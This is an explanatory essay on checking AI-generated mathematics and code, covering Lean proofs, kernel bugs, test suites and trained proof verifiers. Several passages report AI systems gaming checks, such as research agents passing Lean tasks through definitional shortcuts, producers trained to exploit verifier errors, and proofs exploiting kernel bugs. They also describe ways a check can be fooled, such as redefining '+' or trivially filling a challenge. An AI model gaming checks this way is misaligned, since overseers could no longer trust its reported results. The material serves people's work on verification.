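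These positions can be reconciled. Buying a flawed refrigerator is far better than trying to build one, but the buyer may still be unable to tell that a better one was possible for the same money. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the hidden defect costs. A refrigerator that wastes electricity costs its owner a little each month, but a hidden flaw in a bank's payment software could cost more than the bank ever saved by delegating. Wentworth says the claim about household goods is testable, but that testing it would take deep research into many unrelated products.

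The discussion under Wentworth's post also contains several tasks that resist checking for reasons that have little to do with computing time:

- A shopper wants the refrigerator that best serves their own long-term values, but cannot write a test that only that refrigerator would pass. Another participant replied that this is not a hard computational problem, because nobody has turned it into a computational problem at all.
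- A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company cannot test repeatedly. The product fails, and the worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the connector was to blame.
- A reader of a biology paper can look for clumsy signs of invented data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether its result is right.
- A company that outsources some code could ask for a formal proof that the code does what the company wants. Stating exactly what it wants might take as much work as writing the code.

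### Measuring the gap

Researchers have measured in several ways how much better models are at judging answers than producing them. In their self-improvement study, Song and colleagues measured this generation-verification gap as the difference in accuracy between a model's highly rated answers and all its answers. If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the highly rated ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap depends on both the model and the task, and the smallest models in the study had none.

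*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared solving with checking on competition mathematics. The researchers collected 80 recent problems, most of which call for a full argument, not just a final answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them. Mathematical experts with access to the official solutions graded all 1,860 steps and marked 58% correct, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake.

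Each model then graded its own solutions. For all three models, the share of steps the model graded the same way as the experts was higher than the share it had got right on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues cautiously conclude that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the best producers.

However, this comparison sets a low bar, because a grader can make the two shares equal without any skill. If it marks every step correct, the share of steps on which it agrees with the experts equals the share that are correct. If fewer than half the steps are correct, a grader that marks every step wrong does even better. Grading also gets easier after the first mistake, because every step that depends on it is wrong too.

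A stricter measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of correct steps the verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A verifier that gives every step the same verdict scores 50%. On the full set of solutions, GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6% and the older GPT-4.1 56.2%. The weakest verifiers accepted almost every step, and they were roughly the models that are worst at solving such problems. A verifier may therefore need some ability to solve a problem before it can check a solution.

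Finding the first mistake was harder than grading each step. GPT-5 scored 70.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5%, barely better than marking every solution correct. Gemini's score rose to 66.1% when Pandit and colleagues had it grade every step and used the first step it marked wrong as its answer.

The experts' work took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most 15 minutes to write one. Although people took much longer to check a solution than the model took to write it, checking is still worthwhile for someone who needs a proof if it takes less time than writing one without the model.

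Checking a fact means recognising an answer instead of recalling it. In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models could recognise a new fact before they could state it. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the old facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on real facts, including the scores of basketball games. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. The gap between stating and recognising a fact was small for facts that rarely appeared in the training data, because the model could do neither, and for very widely reported facts, because it could do both.

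How useful such a check is depends on what share of the answers are wrong. Davidson and colleagues account for this by subtracting the accuracy of the best blanket verdict (accepting every answer or rejecting every answer) from the accuracy of the check. If half of the proposed basketball scores are false, GPT-5.4 judges 84% of them correctly, 34 points better than accepting them all. If only one in ten is false, it judges about 81% correctly, whereas accepting them all would be right 90% of the time. It still catches 88% of the false scores, so the check might be worth using if accepting a false score does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

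Asking a model from a second company helps less than one might expect. Models from Google and OpenAI were each right about share prices more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Four questions to ask before checking

Suppose an engineer has asked an AI for a program that calculates overtime pay. Before deciding how to check it, the engineer can ask four questions.

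1. **Is there an agreed specification?** Two payroll clerks who read the same employment contract should agree on what someone earned in a given week. If they do not, the engineer has to settle the rule first. Where no full specification is possible, as with the best refrigerator, the overseer can check something narrower, such as its running costs.

2. **Can someone locate a fault?** If the month's wage bill is wrong, the engineer needs to trace the error to a person, a week and a line of code. This is much easier if the program shows its working for each employee. If it prints only a total, the engineer should ask for the work in smaller pieces.

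3. **Would preparation make checking cheaper?** A clerk could work out the pay for 50 awkward cases by hand, which would give the engineer an answer key. If the key takes ten hours to write and cuts each check from two hours to half an hour, it pays for itself by the seventh version of the program. The engineer can also ask the AI for anything that works like a certificate, such as the contract clause behind each rule in the code.

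4. **Which important properties would the check miss?** The answer key would not reveal whether the program leaks bank details or becomes too slow with 10,000 employees. The engineer needs a separate test for speed. If nobody can rule out a leak, the company can run the program on a machine with no network connection.

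## Exact checks: formal proofs and test suites

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with the company as their only author. Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for the site Proofs and Prompts, that OpenAI reported its models took an average of three hours per result. Nobody could referee papers at that speed. But around 45% of them came with code for the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks a proof down to the basic rules of logic. A reader with good reason to trust that check can accept a theorem without following its proof.

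In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how much assurance such code provides. He asks whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. In mid-November, at least one of these questions remained unanswered for many of the OpenAI papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. By then, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

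### Statement, proof term and kernel

A theorem in Lean has a statement, which is code with an exact meaning, and a proof term, which is data that records why the statement holds. A small program called the kernel checks the proof term.

Lean uses type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which a statement is a type of object and a proof is an object of that type. Take the claim "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and then a proof of B, so a proof of the claim is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its halves. The kernel can confirm that the function's output has the right type without any information about A or B. Proofs in research mathematics are much longer, but the kernel checks them the same way, applying fixed rules to one piece at a time.

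People and AI systems almost always write commands such as "simplify this" or "use that lemma" instead of writing proof terms by hand, and Lean's elaborator turns the commands into a proof term. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the elaborator untrusted by design. If it makes a mistake, or if an AI system gives it nonsense, the kernel should reject the result.

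Mathematicians were using proof assistants long before AI could write formal proofs. Thomas Hales led the project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Lean projects usually build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, which human experts review.

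### Matching the statement to the claim

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version with an error that is easy to miss: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. Adding the condition that a, b and c are greater than 0 fixes the error.

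That mistake would show up as soon as someone tried and failed to prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote such a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The statement required the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the condition for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, because it proved the statement as written.

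AI systems also pass checks because of gaps of this kind. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one group of research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

Sometimes the formal statement is sound but is not the result in the paper's title. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the October release that come with Lean code (which would be 40% of the papers, not 45%). For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished at the time. Still, a reader who saw only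 that a paper "has Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved its main theorem. Researchers have begun to build tools for this problem. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, which searches a project for the Lean theorem that best matches each theorem in a paper and checks whether the proof is complete.

Reading the statement can also be a large job, because its meaning depends on every definition it uses. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement is a few lines long, but the definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list, and thought the best evidence that those definitions were right was that Axiom's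 code proved the theorem. This reasoning makes sense for a classification, because a wrong entry on the list would probably make the theorem false. It would not help with the Goldbach example, where the error made the proof possible.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the proofs and statements in an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, from August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, or 379 bytes of proof for each byte that needed an expert's judgement. This ratio overstates the saving, because the statement files also introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's, and an expert would have to compare each one with its standard meaning. The project's own records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed".

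One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in an algebra built from it. Its formal statement in Lean is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi say the right person could read it in an afternoon, but that person must be a specialist in the field, read Lean fluently, and be willing to spend days certifying another organisation's claim. Within a day of the release, a critic argued that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and other people found an apparent error in the critique. After four weeks, no specialist had publicly reported on the 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi also write that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel had already confirmed that the groups have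 it, and only the other definitions remained open to dispute.

Human formalisers make mistakes in statements too. Kallel and El Louadi cite a criticism of a detail in the Kepler project, where a bound on packing density included a constant that could vary between packings. The intended statement needed one constant for all packings. The difference resembles the one between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother", and a kernel would not reject either kind of statement.

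Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this part of the work. A program can compare two formal statements, but somebody has to decide that one of them means what mathematicians mean. They take the argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it in 1988 about computer programs and physical machines. It shows that a person must make the final judgement, but it leaves plenty of room for making that judgement easier:

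- **Put everything in one place.** *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project whose main theorems and the definitions behind them fill a single file. A reader has 170 lines to check, less than a hundredth of the project.
- **Translate back.** For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model turned Lean statements into literal English, with instructions to preserve any errors, and another compared the result with the original conjecture. This can miss a misreading that both models share.
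- **Look for an easy proof.** The researchers behind *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) asked an AI auditor to try to prove or disprove the formal statements by simple means. If a famous theorem falls in a few lines, the statement is probably wrong.
- **Ask the original author.** In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), an author of the original paper helped to audit the AI-written statement and every definition under it.

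### Building the code and comparing the theorem

Someone then has to compile the code, and the largest proofs require an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, on which it compiled. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory do anything, including delete his files.

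Code that compiles may still prove something other than what it seems to. Jason Rute (2025) gives a two-line example in *A better Lean checker*. The first line makes the plus sign between natural numbers mean multiplication. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The code passed the ordinary build, a second run through the kernel and a check of its axioms, and Lean still displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. An expert would notice the trick in code this short, but probably not in a proof of 13 million lines.

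Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for this situation. The overseer writes a short file, the challenge, that contains the statement and a placeholder where the proof should be. The producer supplies a second file, the solution, with the same statement and a real proof. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports them as plain data.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is the same in both.
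3. It confirms that the solution uses only the axioms the overseer has permitted.
4. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the overseer wishes, through a second kernel.

Rute's theorem would fail at step 2, because its plus sign has a different definition from the one in the challenge.

Step 3 matters because an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three axioms: equivalent statements are equal, an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as one. A producer that got stuck could add the missing step as a fourth. The keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof, also appears in the list of axioms. In a later discussion, Rute (2025) suggested that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, but he could imagine a good proof that assumed one important earlier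 result that was too hard to formalise.

Comparator's guarantee is only as good as the challenge. In an example from its documentation, an overseer who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true asks the producer to fill in a blank and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to what they filled in. The overseer expects "true" or "false", but the producer can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the proof trivial. The overseer must also run Comparator before compiling the solution in any other way, since malicious code could otherwise alter the challenge. Lean's official guide reserves Comparator for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and checking proofs from a model whose training rewarded it for passing Lean's checks is arguably another such case.

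### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no gaps or added axioms, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language.

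Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to the kernel and reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. De Moura's team posted a repair within an hour of the report. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that let the faulty expression through. According to de Moura, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Comparator did not protect against the error either, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

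An honest proof was very unlikely to hit this bug, because triggering it required sending definitions straight to the kernel and bypassing the elaborator. The bug matters more when the producer of a proof searches for anything the kernel will accept. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying Lean's checker, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the release history of Lean 3, the previous version. In July 2026 alone, people found several in Lean 4. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers (2026) repaired it on 22 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity model to find more. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening." *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) adds that OpenAI's October proofs use a version of Lean released after three further bugs were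 repaired. That version removes the known bugs, but nobody has proved that the current kernel has no others.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) blamed the design of Lean's kernel, which has built-in rules for complicated definitions, such as a tree whose branches are lists of smaller trees. The Collatz bug was in those rules. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few simple principles and construct everything else outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson, who had worked on the rival system Isabelle, also doubted the value of second kernels and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs Selsam found. That is evidence for second kernels, though Selsam had gone looking for these bugs and nobody had encountered them in a real proof.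 Lean's developers have since described another false proof that nanoda also accepted.

Checking a proof with two kernels is most useful when the kernels were written independently. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied the design of the buggy part.

By November the available checks were much stronger. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof, after going through Buzzard's four questions:

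- **Statement.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the zeta function must have real part ½. (The definition also sets aside the point 1, where the function has no ordinary value.)
- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's.
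- **Validity.** Several kernels in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The export was 62 GB of plain data, so no malicious code in the source could interfere with the kernels. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict, which an overseer should not mistake for a rejection.

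All this was possible within a day because the statement was short and the definitions were old. Most of the October papers have neither advantage, and they have far fewer volunteers.

### The theorem and the written proof

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up" when an outside force acts on the fluid. In a blow-up, a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The company published a written proof and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the formal theorem is correct but show that the two proofs differ.

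Bastounis and colleagues introduce the problem with a school-level example, proving that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and the Lean code was correct, but the user's original argument was still wrong.

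In the Navier–Stokes case, one lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper therefore claims something stronger than Lean has checked. Elsewhere the paper bounds a term involving pressure by one quantity, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on a second quantity and comes from a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that either passage in the paper is wrong.

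This happens because the AI system keeps revising its Lean code, with the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. If a written step is faulty or merely awkward, the system can replace it in the code, and Lean does not compare the code with the written proof. This does not matter to someone who wants to use only the final theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in another problem should check its written proof or use the weaker version in the code.

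Comparing the two proofs by hand took Bastounis and colleagues a lot of time. When they told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This rules out a method that works for every text, but a paper's author can usually clear up an ambiguity or rewrite the sentence.

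### Is a checked proof enough?

The argument about what a machine-checked proof establishes goes back to 1979, when Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematics is reliable because of a social process, in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use a theorem, and come to believe it because it survives. They said that nobody does this with formal proofs that programs work, because those proofs are long and unreadable. Kallel and El Louadi, who recount the debate, think that the three were right about unread proofs but wrong to give up on mechanical checking. They contrast the dispute over Connes's conjecture with a May 2026 case in which AI generated a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about points one unit apart. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and W. T. Gowers published a digested version of the counterexample on the day OpenAI announced it, and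 the result entered the literature within weeks.

Hales values mathematics for its consistency and for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, formal proofs are valuable because a program has checked every step, down to the foundations, which would take a person far too long. Hales also reassures mathematicians who learned set theory and are wary of type theory. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that version of the type theory would therefore imply one in the enlarged set theory. This supports the consistency of the logic but not the correctness of every program that implements it, and the Collatz bug was a fault in a program.

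Friedman, in the essay on OpenAI's papers, believes results that Lean has verified but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman sees proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it, and thinks mathematicians learn by playing both parts. Lean can do the sceptic's checking, but its certificate doesn't teach the reader why the theorem is true. This is a real loss for a mathematician but a smaller one for an overseer, because most of what people know rests on testimony, and a proof that anyone can run through several kernels is easier to check than most testimony.

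Formal checking can also help people to understand a proof. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof of one of his own theorems, and challenged others to formalise it. A team under Johan Commelin succeeded with only minor corrections, and Lean's developers say that the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Lipton (2020), in *the future of mathematics*, observed that people were now asking whether mathematics should become more like programming, whereas in 1979 they had asked whether programming should become more like mathematics.

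### Test suites

Programmers usually have a test suite for their code, and rarely a formal proof that it works. The suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This is an exact check too, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a program that recognises leap years, then tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all three tests but is wrong about 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Passing the tests proves only that the program is right about those three years. If the AI also writes the tests, it may leave out 2100 for the same reason it got the rule wrong.

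A proof can cover every input. Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing any data up to a size limit and decompressing it gives back the original. No test suite could check every case, since even a ten-byte file has about 10²⁴ possible contents.

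Testing is still useful after a proof. In *who watches the watchers*, the programmer kirancodes tested compression code that AI agents had built and verified in Lean, and found two bugs, neither of which was a mistake in the proof. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct.

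Tests can also reject correct work. If the request was for the leap-year program to report an error for the year 0, but the test looks for the exact words "invalid year", a program that reports "year must be positive" fails. This happened in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which AI systems fix real faults in open-source software and the projects' own tests grade the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, even though human engineers had already screened this version of the benchmark for unfair tests. When AI-written code fails a test, an engineer should therefore check whether the test requires something the request did not mention before sending the code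 back.

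## Trained verifiers: models that grade solutions

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs in ordinary prose, and expert graders mark each one out of 7. A proof assistant cannot check such a proof until someone translates it into formal code, and test suites don't apply to it. To grade such proofs automatically, developers train a model on examples that people or programs have already graded. The model then predicts the grade an expert would give a new proof.

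### Grading answers and grading steps

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier on school mathematics problems. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, the verifier scored them, and the system kept the one with the highest score. This method helps when a model solves a problem only occasionally, because the verifier just has to pick out a correct one from the many attempts.

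Cobbe's verifier learned from labels based on final answers, a method researchers now call outcome grading. These labels are easy to produce, since a program can compare any number of solutions with a problem's known answer. But outcome grading also labels a solution correct when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. It also doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare.

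In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people grade each step instead. This method, called process grading, can catch the crossed-out sixes, but the labels take far more work. Experts labeling the Hard2Verify benchmark spent about 16 minutes per step, including reviews, though they were grading Olympiad solutions, which are much harder to grade than school mathematics.

Other researchers have tried to label steps automatically, for example by counting a step as good if a model that continues from it often reaches the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Crossing out the sixes would pass, because it leads to the right answer. One leading verifier of this general type scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first mistake on an older benchmark, where most problems had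 short answers, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Some of that drop must be due to the harder problems.

Human graders also have to decide whether to keep reading after the first error. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvancedMathBench* that they should, because AI-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before the mistake that ruins the argument. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix.

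### Training a verifier to grade proofs

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for training a verifier on prose proofs. The researchers had a general DeepSeek model write proofs for 17,503 contest problems. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so they had it revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a serious gap.

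The verifier receives the problem and the proof, but no official solution. It lists any faults and then gives a score. In reinforcement learning, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the verifier's. For example, if the verifier gives 1, its reward is 0.5 when the mathematician gave 0.5, and 0 when the mathematician gave 0.

Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right low score earned the full reward even if the fault it reported did not exist. Anyone who acted on its report would change a correct part of the proof and leave the real error in place. To fix this, mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports on whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so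 that a right score with worthless reasons earned nothing.

The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that graded the reports also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier grades highly but that are no better.

Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test. They also rewarded a verifier for its reasons, but their meta-verifier compared those reasons with an expert's notes on the same proof. They then tested whether each version's verdicts matched the experts' on 94 unseen proofs. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, except the last, which is for comparison.

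| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Must accept a proof eight times out of eight | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 80.0% |

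Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject wrong proofs, but the test was so small that the gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. The choice of training examples made a larger difference. Most of the extra proofs that experts labelled were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject proofs too often. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then adding the successful repairs as correct examples. The final verifier beat GPT-5.5 on both measures, although it started from a much weaker model.

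### Training the producer against the verifier

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's score as the reward for a producer. They noticed that when the producer wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward. The verifier's score for the proof counts for 0.76 of the total. The other 0.24 depends on how closely the producer's own score for the proof matches the verifier's, multiplied by a grade for the faults it lists. If that grade is perfect, the rewards are as follows:

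| Verifier's score for the proof | Producer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The producer does best by giving its proof the same score the verifier will give it, whatever the proof's quality. But a wrong proof that the verifier accepts receives as much reward as a correct one, so training can also teach the producer to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

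As the producer improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Experts take longer and longer to label them, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each report of a fault several times, and the report stands if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

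Automatic labelling relies on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. A label of 1 is the weakest, because it means only that repeated searches found no fault. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, proofs containing that error will get a 1, and the next verifier will learn to accept them.

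### Results at the Olympiad

By the end of training, a single DeepSeek model both wrote and graded proofs. For hard problems, it wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones based on the faults it had found. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

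DeepSeek also compared its model's single attempts with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, and its model scored highest in every category. This is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek graded the attempts with its own verifier and had trained its model to score well with that verifier.

In July 2026 a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, achieved the first perfect Olympiad score by an AI, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). NVIDIA's entry scored lower but is more informative about verification, because the company released its models and training data and measured its verifier's errors. NVIDIA kept DeepSeek's reward for the producer but dropped the part that rewarded self-assessment, as Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system scored 30 out of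 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

During the competition, two versions of NVIDIA's model each graded every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were perfect. It accepted proofs for four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two problems, it submitted its best unaccepted attempts, which got one point each. The system's own grades implied a total about two points higher than the official one, as did the grades given afterwards by a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model graders share a blind spot, though two proofs are not much evidence.

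They also tested the verifier on 300 proofs from practice problems, with the same jury deciding which were correct. An unusually large share were difficult, high-scoring proofs. Requiring all 16 grades to be perfect let through only 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring 14 out of 16 let through 17.0% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. If the jury shares the verifier's blind spots, the true false acceptance rates are higher.

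The strict rule suits this system because the system can keep revising a correct proof it has wrongly rejected, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The rule would be less useful to someone like Liam Price, who had a single proof and wanted to know whether it was right. If a verifier rejects most correct proofs as well as nearly all wrong ones, its rejection is weak evidence that a proof is wrong.

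The strict rule also accepted one proof that deserved no marks. The proof claimed to find the best possible value of a quantity, but an explicit counterexample shows that the value is wrong. Three versions of NVIDIA's model had each given the proof eight perfect grades.

### Training a producer to be easier to check

A verifier used in training also affects how the producer writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

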